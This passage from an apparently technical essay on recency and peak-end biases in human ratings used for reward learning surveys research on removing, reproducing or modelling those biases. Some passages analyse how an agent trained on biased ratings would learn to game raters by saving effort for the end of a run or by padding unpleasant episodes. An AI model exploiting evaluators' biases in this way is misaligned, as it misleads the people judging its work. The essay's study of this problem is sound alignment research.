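The argument from rights does not apply to raters in the extension role. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they generally turned away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If designers like these think steady work is better than a strong finish, a rater who picks plan B has failed to do what they wanted.

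A designer who treats ratings as evidence can also correct them, but needs a reason to. An investigator who knows that a witness's watch runs ten minutes fast can, without insult, subtract ten minutes from every time the witness gives. Correction is harder to justify when raters are evidence about a community's views, because it depends on what the designer wants to learn. Removing recency bias would make a prediction of how people will react when they first see a system's work less accurate, since the bias is part of that reaction, but the same bias makes it harder to learn what people value on reflection.

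Raters have a claim to have their bias reproduced only if they have authority. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just from doing the job. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to be bound by them. Such consent is seldom explicit, and representative groups are rare because annotation is expensive and depends heavily on crowdworkers. This argument therefore supports reproducing the bias in few of the rating schemes that developers use.

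Where raters do have authority, that authority depends on their independence from the designers, so overruling them is inconsistent with it. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its annotators as independent while keeping control itself. A company would be doing this if it adjusted its raters' verdicts for recency and then told the public that a representative panel had decided how its system should behave.

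Designers who respect a panel's authority can still reduce the bias. They can let the panel replay the run before it votes, as a court might let a jury rewatch a recording. This gives the panel more information without changing the authority of its verdict. They can also ask for fewer overall verdicts. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. Evidence can settle whether an agent finished its work, while a panel may be the right judge of whether the agent should have been allowed to read private files along the way. Neither question requires anyone to sum up six hours in one score, the task in which recency has the most influence.

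### Whether there is an unbiased rater to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, raise a deeper problem for anyone who wants to correct people's choices. They criticise a common approach in behavioural economics, which they call preference purification. An economist using this approach attributes inconsistencies in people's choices to error and tries to work out what they would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology doesn't support the existence of such an agent.

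The usual example is a cafeteria where a customer takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Saying what the customer would choose without the influence of the display assumes that there is an answer. But the customer may have no false beliefs about either food and may have reasoned correctly. They may just want whichever they see first, in which case no display reveals what they really prefer.

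Horter and colleagues' assumption that raters have true preferences is open to the same objection. A rater without limits of memory and attention would not necessarily add up rewards. In the two-plan example, a tiny change in γ reverses the rater's choice. A real person may have no settled view on how much an idle first hour should count against a brilliant last one, and may answer differently depending on whether they see a video or a chart. There would then be no definite choice that the person would make without the bias.

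One reply is that a designer can correct some answers by asking the actual rater again, without assuming a hidden chooser. Kahneman and colleagues report unpublished experiments in which people read descriptions of the two cold-water trials instead of going through them. When people judged the descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak–end rule and rated the long trial as less bad. When they compared the two side by side, which makes it obvious that the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, they almost always chose the short one. If a rater who knows about both judgements wants the designer to use the second, the designer isn't inventing a preference for them.

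Infante and colleagues could answer that a side-by-side comparison is just another context, one that happens to encourage addition. The point is fair for plans A and B, since each is better at a different time and raters might disagree even after careful study. It is much weaker for the cold water, because hardly anyone who sees the comparison defends the longer trial. The objection therefore limits what a designer can claim to have recovered, but the clearest corrections still stand.

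The view that people have no preferences that hold in every context doesn't support reproducing the bias either. If it is right, the rating someone gives after watching a video once is no closer to what they really want than any other rating they might give. The designer chose the video, its length and when to ask for the rating, and could have chosen differently.

### Training on the predicted rating

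If raters give some moments more weight than others, a reward model that allows unequal weights will predict their ratings better than one that adds up every step equally. A designer can confirm this by testing both models on ratings that neither was trained on. The designer can't test estimates of the underlying rewards this way, but doesn't need to know those rewards if the only goal is to raise the rating.

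To reproduce the ratings that raters would actually give, the designer has to include the bias in the reward model and leave it in the reward. The standard preference model ignores the bias. It inflates the rewards for plan B's late activity, but an agent trained on those rewards has no reason to save that activity for the end. If the agent did all ten steps at the start and then stood idle, the recency-weighted rater would give the run about 0.2, far below plan A's 9.9.

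This creates a practical problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and a rating with unequal weights belongs to the run as a whole. One solution is to work out what the rating would be if the run stopped now, and to pay the agent the change since the previous step. The changes always add up to the final rating. The series of discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8, 4 shows what this does under the peak–end rule:

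| Discomfort now | Worst so far | Judgement if it stopped now | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | +3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | +3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The last five minutes are uncomfortable, but they lower the remembered discomfort by 2, so an agent that minimises remembered discomfort would be rewarded for adding them. Recency weighting has a similar effect. If T is the rater's faded tally so far and r is the new reward, the next step changes the tally by r − (1 − γ)T. With γ = 0.9, this is the new reward minus a tenth of the old tally. An agent that follows plan A builds up a tally close to 10, after which another step of steady work worth 1 earns it almost nothing.

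In both cases the reward depends on the past, so the agent needs some record of the past to act well. A discomfort of 4 lowers the judgement when it follows an 8 and raises it when it follows a 2. If the agent can observe only the present situation, the same action will seem to earn different rewards at random.

Early and colleagues built a system that learns both the reward and a running summary of the trajectory so far. It uses an LSTM, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The training data are complete trajectories, each with a single score. The network predicts a reward at every step, and training adjusts it until the rewards along each trajectory add up as nearly as possible to that trajectory's score. While the agent trains, the network gives it the predicted reward and the current summary after each action, and the summary becomes part of what the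 agent observes.

They tested this on five simulated tasks. In four of them, the agent moved around a square and earned rewards in a treasure zone, but the rewards depended on something that its position didn't show:

- **Timer:** the zone costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and pays a point per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the zone slides from side to side.
- **Key:** the zone pays nothing until the agent has picked up a key.
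- **Charger:** the zone pays more the longer the agent has spent charging elsewhere.

In the fifth task, a lunar lander had to stay on its pad for 50 steps and then take off again and hover.

A reward model without memory could not learn these tasks. On the key task, its mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's score was 7.76, while the three versions with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. One of those versions predicts the score of the run so far and obtains each reward by subtraction, as in the discomfort table. It predicted total scores on the key task better than the others, but its errors on individual rewards were about ten times those of the version that predicted them best. That version outputs rewards directly, using both the summary and the current step. Subtraction gives exact rewards when the designer knows the rater's formula, but a network that has to learn the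 formula can predict totals accurately and still get the individual rewards wrong.

Agents trained with the best version came closest to agents given the true rewards and hidden information, and outperformed them on the timer and lander tasks. Only this version reliably taught the lander to hover. It also tolerated errors in the scores. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to shuffle at least 30% of the scores among trajectories before it did as badly as the memoryless model with clean scores.

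All the scores came from formulas, not people, and none of the formulas included a recency bias or a peak–end rule. The timer task comes closest, since the same position is worth more late in the run than early. This suggests such a network could learn a rater's extra weight on late steps. But the memory in these tasks holds facts about the world, such as the key or the charge, not a rater's lingering impressions.

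### Whether the weights reach the agent

Tang and colleagues (2024) separate two things that Early and colleagues' network combines. Their model is CoDeTr, short for Composite Delayed Reward Transformer. It gives every step of a sequence a reward r̂ₜ, which can depend on what came before, and an importance weight wₜ. The score of the sequence is the weighted sum

Σₜ wₜ · r̂ₜ

The weights come from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that compares every step in the sequence with the others. This lets a step's weight depend on what happened after it as well as before, as the peak–end rule requires. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a similar layer but is trained on comparisons between clips instead of scores.

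Tang and colleagues set out to capture the extra importance that human feedback gives to critical moments, and they want the agent to raise the weighted score. In simulated locomotion tasks, agents trained with CoDeTr did better than those trained with the comparison methods. The scores were synthetic, as in Early and colleagues' experiments. Tang and colleagues computed them from the simulator's step rewards with formulas more complicated than a sum.

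However, they describe feeding the rewards r̂ₜ into the agent's training. Whether this reproduces the bias depends on whether the weights are included. If CoDeTr learned the recency-weighted rater perfectly, an agent that received each reward multiplied by its weight would follow plan B, while one that received only the rewards would follow plan A. Stating the goal in terms of the weighted score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

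Because r̂ₜ can depend on the past, the rewards can also include some of the rater's extra weight. If every sequence has 50 steps, the network can count the steps and raise the reward as the end approaches, leaving the weights equal. The predicted scores would be the same, but an agent trained on the rewards alone would now learn the bias.

Another training method deliberately borrows a human bias. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based *KTO* on prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The theory holds that people are loss-averse, meaning that losing a sum of money bothers them more than winning the same sum pleases them. KTO trains a language model on responses that people have marked as good or bad. It measures each response against a reference point and weights the two kinds separately, so a bad response can count for more than a good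 one. KTO shows that a formula from the psychology of bias can be useful in training, but it is only an analogy for recency and salience. It weights whole responses differently, not moments within a response, and the designer sets the weights by hand instead of learning them from raters. KTO is justified by the quality of the models it trains, and that would be a reason to use the formula even if it didn't describe how people feel.

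Better prediction is a good reason to use unequal weights in the preference model, but not by itself a reason to train the agent on the weighted score. Reproducing the bias does have the advantage of depending less on how the model splits the score between reward and weight. If the model assigns too much reward and too little weight to the late activity, the two errors can cancel in the weighted score, whereas an agent trained on the rewards alone is exposed to the full error in the reward.

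## The case for modelling the bias and training without it

A designer who trains an agent on the underlying rewards needs to estimate them fairly accurately, and the main evidence for them is a set of biased choices. Modelling the bias is a way to infer the rewards from those choices. If the preference model includes recency bias, it can fit a rater's choice of plan B over plan A without raising the reward for B's late activity from 2 to 5.3.

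Modelling the bias makes it possible to learn from suspect labels, which have almost no influence under Horter and colleagues' method, because even a biased choice depends partly on what the rater values. Raters can also watch and answer as they normally would. Unlike an agent that maximises the predicted rating, an agent trained with the bias removed gains nothing by saving its effort for the end.

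### Preferences behind inconsistent choices

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the idea to people who give in to temptation. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of this pattern. It multiplies the value of a reward that is d days away by

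1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, the extra day makes little difference and the larger sum wins.

Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a small grid in search of lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program designed on the assumption that people choose what they like best, apart from random slips, would treat Alice's lunch as evidence that she prefers doughnuts.

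Their algorithm instead considers a large set of possible people. Each has particular tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a value of k and a level of randomness, and each either foresees temptation or doesn't. The algorithm computes how likely each person would be to take the observed walks, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each person is given those walks. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%. A version without hyperbolic discounting found a preference for the doughnut shop more likely and had to treat the café trip as random.

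To check whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% agreed that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The result shows that people find the explanation plausible, but it can't show that the explanation is right, because the person is fictional.

Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The model should include discounting to explain how the smoker chooses, but an assistant serving the smoker's own goals would not buy the cigarettes. Unlike smokers and lunchers, who overweight the near future when planning, raters overweight the recent past when judging a past run. The same method applies to raters, with recency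 weights in place of the hyperbolic discount.

### Weights that the agent never receives

*Preference Transformer* applied a similar split to real human choices between clips. Like CoDeTr, it scores a clip by the weighted sum of its rewards, Σₜ wₜ · r̂ₜ, and only the weights can depend on later steps. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, produces both the rewards and the weights. The weights in each clip add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. This made no difference to how the clips compared, because they all had the same length, but if clips varied in length, averaging would build duration neglect into the preference model.

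Once the network has learned to predict the raters' choices, the agent trains on r̂ₜ without using wₜ. This is the arrangement needed to model the bias and train without it, although the developers had a different aim. They cited psychological research on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments to justify the weights, but they treated the weights as a way to give critical events the importance they deserve and suggested using them in the agent's training in future work.

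The developers rated the clips themselves. They compared two three-second clips at a time, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. This took at most ten minutes for most tasks and one to two hours for the longest. They compared their model with two others that weighted every step equally. One computed each reward from the current step alone, and the other used an LSTM, the memory network in Early and colleagues' experiments, so its rewards could depend on earlier steps. The table gives average scores over four tasks of each kind. For navigation and locomotion, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is an expert's. For manipulation, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

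| Tasks and source of the choices | Preference Transformer | Equal weights, with memory | Equal weights, no memory | Agent given the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze navigation, human | 49.4 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion, human | 83.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 84.4 |
| Robot-arm manipulation, human | 74.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Maze navigation, scripted | 50.0 | 39.0 | 26.3 | 58.8 |

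Preference Transformer's lead over the memoryless model is large on the mazes and small on manipulation. In the last row, a script chose whichever clip had the higher plain sum of true rewards, so the labels contained no recency or salience bias. Preference Transformer still led by 24 points, compared with 29 points on human choices. Most of the gain on the mazes therefore probably doesn't come from learning a bias.

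Rewards that depend on the past are a likelier cause. In a separate demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, whereas an agent whose reward model had no memory failed to learn it. A reward model needs a record of the first rotation to reward the second. The LSTM also had a memory and did much worse on the mazes, but it is a different kind of network, so comparing it with the transformer doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Testing the same transformer with equal weights would have isolated that effect.

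No one tested whether the learned weights were biases, either. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, and the weights rose sharply when it turned towards the goal or flipped over. The rise at a flip could be salience bias, because a flip is striking, or raters may just have been following the written instructions, which told them to mark down a robot that had fallen even if it had ended up closer to the goal. A flip also matters to the task, because a flipped robot can't finish the maze. If a weight reflects something that matters, an agent trained without the weight will give that thing too little priority. Here the learned reward also fell when the robot flipped, so the agent still had a reason to stay upright.

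The way Preference Transformer computes rewards during the agent's training gives some protection against recency bias. Like CoDeTr, the network could build the bias into its rewards by raising them towards the end of a clip. But to reward a step during training, it takes the last 100 steps as input and uses only the reward for the latest one. After the first 100 steps of a run, every step is therefore at the end of its own window when it is rewarded. A boost that depended only on position would apply to all of these steps about equally, so the agent would have little reason to delay anything. Activities that usually come late in the raters' clips could still get inflated rewards.

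### Why choices alone can't separate bias from value

The main objection to modelling the bias is that a designer who has only the raters' choices has nothing to check them against, and so can't tell whether they are biased. Similarly, an investigator needs another clock to find out that a witness's watch is fast.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a very general version of this. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. For raters, the planner is the preference model. We could claim that a rater loves idleness and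 hates steady work, and pair this claim with a preference model that returns the answers the rater gave. Further answers could not contradict this claim as long as we could extend the preference model to fit them.

The obvious reply is that this explanation is contrived and that we should prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they point out three absurd explanations that need little more than a description of the behaviour itself:

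- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than these. An explanation that people would accept probably has to be longer, since it must also specify which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they operate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this second point only informally, but they prove that reversing the sign of the reward, and changing the planner to match, gives an explanation about as simple as the original. We therefore can't use simplicity even to decide whether a person is pursuing a goal or avoiding it. An agent that picked the wrong explanation could do very badly, because we can't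 rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these, but people must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that fairly weak assumptions, combined with enough data, could resolve the remaining ambiguity. Their proof also allows for any planner at all, whereas a designer worried about recency has a specific and quite simple distortion in mind.

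The problem survives in much more restricted models, however. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies comparisons by raters with limited attention. If p is the probability that the rater picks one option over the other, the model says

ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the option is on careful reflection, and β is how much of that difference the rater notices. The term η covers everything else that pushes the rater towards the option, including habit, order and salience. Xing proves that for any rewards and any values of β, some values of η fit the choice probabilities exactly.

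Very different explanations can fit the rater's choices between the two plans. The rater picks B about 96% of the time, so the left side of the equation is about 3.1. If β is 1, B could be better by 3.1, with nothing else affecting the rater, or A could be better by 30, the difference between the plain sums of 50 and 20, with B's strong finish biasing the rater towards B by 33.1. Collecting more answers would measure the 96% more precisely but wouldn't favour either explanation.

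Checking the choices for consistency doesn't help much either. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single set of scores fits their choices. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). This is evidence that a single score per model misses something, but the votes came from many people and covered many questions, and pooling them can create cycles by itself. More importantly for recency, a heavily biased rater can make perfectly consistent choices. If the rater weights every clip by the same formula, each clip gets one score, and ranking the clips by that score never produces a cycle.

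Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a similar result for an AI system that watches a user choose repeatedly among options that pay off at random, like slot machines. The user learns from experience which option is best. Suppose a biased user fails to notice half of all wins, so that a machine that pays out 80% of the time seems to pay out 40% of the time. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose machines all pay out half as often. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart better than chance, however long the observer watches.

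### Showing the same event early and late

A designer can learn more by changing what raters see. Suppose a rater multiplies the reward at each step by a weight that depends only on the step's position in the clip, then adds up the results. If some event always happens at the end of the clips, the designer can infer only the product of its reward and its weight from the rater's choices, because doubling the weight predicts the same choices as doubling the reward.

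Suppose a rater compares two clips of a robot that are identical except that the robot spills some water at the end of one. The table shows how often the rater should prefer the clip without the spill under three explanations, both in this case and when the spill comes at the start instead.

| Explanation | Spill at the end | Spill at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spill costs 1, and the end of the clip counts double | 88% | 73% |
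| A spill costs 2, and every moment counts equally | 88% | 88% |
| A spill costs 1 early and 2 late, and every moment counts equally | 88% | 73% |

If we show the rater only late spills, all three explanations fit the data. If we also show early spills and the rater is more forgiving of them, we can reject the explanation that a spill always carries a penalty of 2. The test works because moving a spill earlier changes its weight but not its reward.

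Moving an event to measure recency bias fails if the event's value depends on when it happens. A late spill may really be worse, because the robot has no time left to mop it up. Moving the spill then changes both its reward and the weight the rater gives it, and we can't tell from the rater's choices which change made them more forgiving. If a late spill should lower the reward by 2 and we attribute half of that to recency bias, we will train the agent to take too little care to avoid spills near the end of its work. Raters may also give weight to an ending because of the situation it leaves the agent in.

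One way to deal with this is to change where the clip ends without moving the event. Suppose a robot spills water ten minutes into a run. One clip stops just after the spill, and another continues for two uneventful minutes. The spill happens at the same point of the task in both, so any value that depends on its timing is the same. If raters are more forgiving after watching the longer clip, recency is a good explanation. The longer clip might also reassure them that the spill did no damage, so the designer should tell both groups of raters what happened afterwards.

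Neither version of the test works for salience, because a crash is striking wherever it occurs. The designer would have to change how striking the event looks without changing the event, which could be done by showing some raters a video of the crash and giving others a written log of the same facts. If those who read the log penalise the crash less, seeing it probably accounts for some of the viewers' penalty, though the readers may also have failed to grasp how bad it was.

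Biechy and colleagues show why the change has to suit the bias. To detect confirmation bias, they let the observer force an option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user switches to another option, while a biased user with a strong prior belief in the first one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. They prove that a long enough series of failures can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the biased user is confident enough at the start. But forced failures don't help identify a user who misses half of all wins, because that user sees failures the same way anyone else does. Since recency bias depends on an event's position in the clip, the designer should vary that position.

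Other kinds of measurement could supply information that comparisons alone don't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that assign each response an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons can't determine both, since doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Adding two reference measurements for each response is enough to determine them. Xing suggests recording how long raters take to answer. An even split of votes could mean that two runs are equally good or that raters missed an important difference, and response times might help distinguish these cases.

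### When the assumed bias is wrong

Even with such tests, a designer can only estimate the bias. Suppose the rater's true γ is 0.9 and we fit a recency-weighted preference model to the choice between plans A and B, fixing the value of steady work at 1 and of idleness at 0. Each step of B's late activity is really worth 2, but the value we infer for it depends on the γ we assume.

| Assumed γ | Inferred value of a late step in B | Plain sum for A | Plain sum for B | Plan the agent follows |
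| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no bias) | 5.3 | 50 | 53 | B |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 50 | 27 | A |
| 0.9 (correct) | 2.0 | 50 | 20 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 50 | 18 | A |

Ignoring the bias leads the agent to the worse plan. Assuming a recency bias that is too weak or too strong gives somewhat wrong rewards, but the agent still follows the better plan. This is only one comparison between two very different plans, and the choice between more closely matched plans would be more sensitive to γ.

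In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of many biases. They simulated people acting in small artificial worlds and tried to infer each person's rewards from their actions. The biases included several forms of short-sightedness, overconfidence about random events, and an "extremal" bias, based on duration neglect, which makes a person care about the best moment of a run instead of the total reward. Because the people were simulated, the researchers could check every inference against the true rewards.

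This work usually assumes that people choose the best action apart from random mistakes, which is the counterpart for actions of the standard preference model. When the simulated people were biased, this assumption could give less accurate beliefs about their rewards than ignoring their behaviour altogether. In one example, a short-sighted walker goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps it plans ahead. An observer who assumes the walker is far-sighted concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming none, and even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped.

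Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. They simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of priorities. An observer with no information about a driver's priorities would have a log loss (a penalty for giving the truth a low probability) of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead lowered this only to 1.383, because such drivers all merged in much the same way. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead lowered it to 0.690, because short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed revealed their priorities by leaving the road to try to overtake.

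Something similar can happen with raters. A rater who judged plans A and B by their plain sums would almost always choose A, so we couldn't tell whether A was better by 10 or by 30. The recency-weighted rater's split of 96% to 4% is much more sensitive to the rewards, so we can learn more about them from it if we know γ. This is an argument for keeping biased labels and modelling the bias instead of discarding the labels. This benefit also depends the most on getting the bias right, since Chan and colleagues note that exploiting irrational behaviour in this way requires a precise model of it.

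*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of a person can badly mislead the designer who uses it. In any task with continuous actions, such as steering, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to what the model predicts, but whose true rewards are very far from those the designer infers. The construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

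The hopeful answer rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly speaking, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2 / c) · D

where D is the average gap between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. For people who discount the future at a different rate from the one the designer assumes, D is at most a constant times

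|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount and γ* the true one. When both are close to 0.9, dividing by the bottom of this fraction multiplies the difference by about 100. When both are close to 0.99, it multiplies the difference by about 10,000. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for people who look far ahead. These discounts apply to future rewards in planning, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to a rater's memory of a run.

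Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. They then inferred the pad's location from the program's flights using a series of assumed models, which ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The inferred location became more accurate as the assumed model became more like the players, with no sudden failures.

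These results assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the rater were correct. They therefore describe how errors grow after something like the early-and-late test has distinguished between explanations that otherwise fit the data equally well. If those explanations remain tied, even a correct model of the rater leaves the reward undetermined.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

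Instead of choosing a formula for the bias, a designer could try to have a neural network learn it along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with 12 types of simulated people, who navigated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and half of the types also acted partly at random. The researchers inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations and measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by planning with them. They also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves in new mazes.

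| How the method treats the person | Reward earned, average over 12 types | Correct predictions for the perfect planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns bias and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assumes random mistakes only | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learns bias and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

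The method that learned everything from scratch predicted behaviour best, including that of the short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted people, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. This is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The network found a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but not the combination that had generated it. Testing a preference model on new choices can show that it describes raters well, but not that it has divided their scores correctly between reward and bias.

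The two methods that did well each made an extra assumption. One started by assuming that people are close to rational. The other used the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations to learn how people plan, then inferred the remaining rewards. Both outperformed the methods that assumed a fixed type of person, although the imprecision of their networks lowered their scores considerably. For the perfect planner, an exact formula for planning recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learned planners recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. But the same formula averaged only 71.9% over all 12 types, because it failed badly on people who acted partly at random. Shah and colleagues recommend an approach between the two extremes that combines the flexibility of learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

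Recency bias suits this compromise because a formula with one unknown, γ, may describe it well enough. The designer could estimate γ from runs whose rewards are known, then keep it fixed when inferring rewards on the real task. The designer could base these runs on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery-van game, in which the researchers taught raters the value of every coin and sheep. This approach assumes that people weight endings the same way in the game as in the real task, and Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption very strong. Three-move van routes would probably be a poor guide to how raters judge six hours of work, so the calibration runs would need to be about as long as the real ones.

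## How strongly raters weight endings and striking moments

The choice between removing, reproducing and modelling the bias matters little unless raters give endings and striking moments enough extra weight to change what an agent learns. If the extra weight is small, the standard preference model will do. There is strong evidence that people give these moments extra weight when they look back on their own experiences. The evidence on people judging AI systems is much thinner, and the results conflict.

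### People judging their own experiences

*All’s well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people evaluate past experiences. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with its overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The beginning, least intense moment, trend and variability of the experience had weaker effects, and its duration had essentially none.

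However, the average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did. The two measures overlap, since an experience with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too. When clips have the same length, ranking them by their average is the same as ranking them by partial return, so a large peak–end correlation doesn't prove that the standard preference model would predict badly. To find how much extra weight raters give to peaks and endings, we need to know how much the peak and end add to a prediction that already uses the average.

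Extra weight on the peak and end may not be enough to change a rater's choice. Suppose a rater gives weight w to the average of the peak and end, and weight 1 − w to the average of all the steps. In the two-plan example, plan A scores 1 on both measures. Plan B scores 2 on the peak-end average but only 0.4 on the full average, so its combined score is 0.4 + 1.6w. The rater prefers B only if w is above 0.375. A rater with a w of 0.25 is biased but still picks A.

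In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (2020), Lim, Yoon and colleagues asked 66 young men to rate photographs of women for attractiveness, and later to rate their overall satisfaction with sequences of four or seven of these photographs. Each photograph stayed on screen for 1.3 seconds, so a sequence lasted about five or nine seconds, not much longer than the clips in many robot experiments. The average of the individual ratings predicted overall satisfaction better than the peak–end rule did, although the peak and the end were both still significant predictors.

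The same men also rated longer sequences, drawn from 100 photographs. A model based only on a window of recent photographs did better for these sequences than one that used them all. When Lim and colleagues instead fitted a discount on earlier photographs, the men's discount rates correlated with their working-memory capacity. Recency bias may therefore grow with sequence length, as people lose track of the beginning. If so, experiments with short clips will underestimate the bias for long tasks.

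### When the effect weakens

*The Retrospective Evaluation of Payment Sequences* (Langer, Sarin and Weber, 2000) tested how people judge series of payments. When participants simply received the payments, they mostly chose the series with the highest total, and no other feature had a systematic effect. When the payments depended on their performance in strenuous tasks, they often failed to choose the highest total. They showed strong duration neglect and a weaker but significant end effect, and the number of peak losses strongly influenced their choices.

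We might expect little bias from a rater who compares two short looping clips, because that rater is much like the people who received payments without working for them. We might expect more from a rater who has supervised an agent all afternoon and fixed its mistakes, because that rater is closer to the people who earned their payments. However, neither group in the experiment was judging someone else's work.

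Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, studied people who did judge others, using the series of discomfort ratings described earlier, such as 2, 5, 8, 4. In the original 1992 experiment, participants could see the whole series and had nothing to remember, yet duration explained only 3% of the variation in their judgements. Liersch and McKenzie suspected that presenting the ratings as a column of numbers led people to average them.

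Each of 113 students judged 36 episodes in one of three formats: a bar chart or one of two number lists. The bar chart always had room for 50 minutes, however short the episode. The empty space might draw attention to duration, so one of the number lists also had empty spaces up to 50 minutes. The table shows which rule best explained each student's judgements.

| Format | Sum of all ratings | Average of all ratings | Average of peak and end | None of these |
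| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| Number list with empty spaces | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Bar chart | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Duration neglect disappeared with the bar chart but persisted with the two number lists, where the average judgement rose only from 45 to 48 on a 100-point scale as episodes lengthened from 15 to 35 minutes. The chart's effect depended on its fixed width. When Liersch and McKenzie cut the chart off where the episode ended in a second experiment, the share of students who added up the ratings fell from 33% to 13%, and some duration neglect returned. The students had apparently been judging how much of the space the bars filled. A designer who shows raters charts of an agent's runs should therefore give every chart the same time axis.

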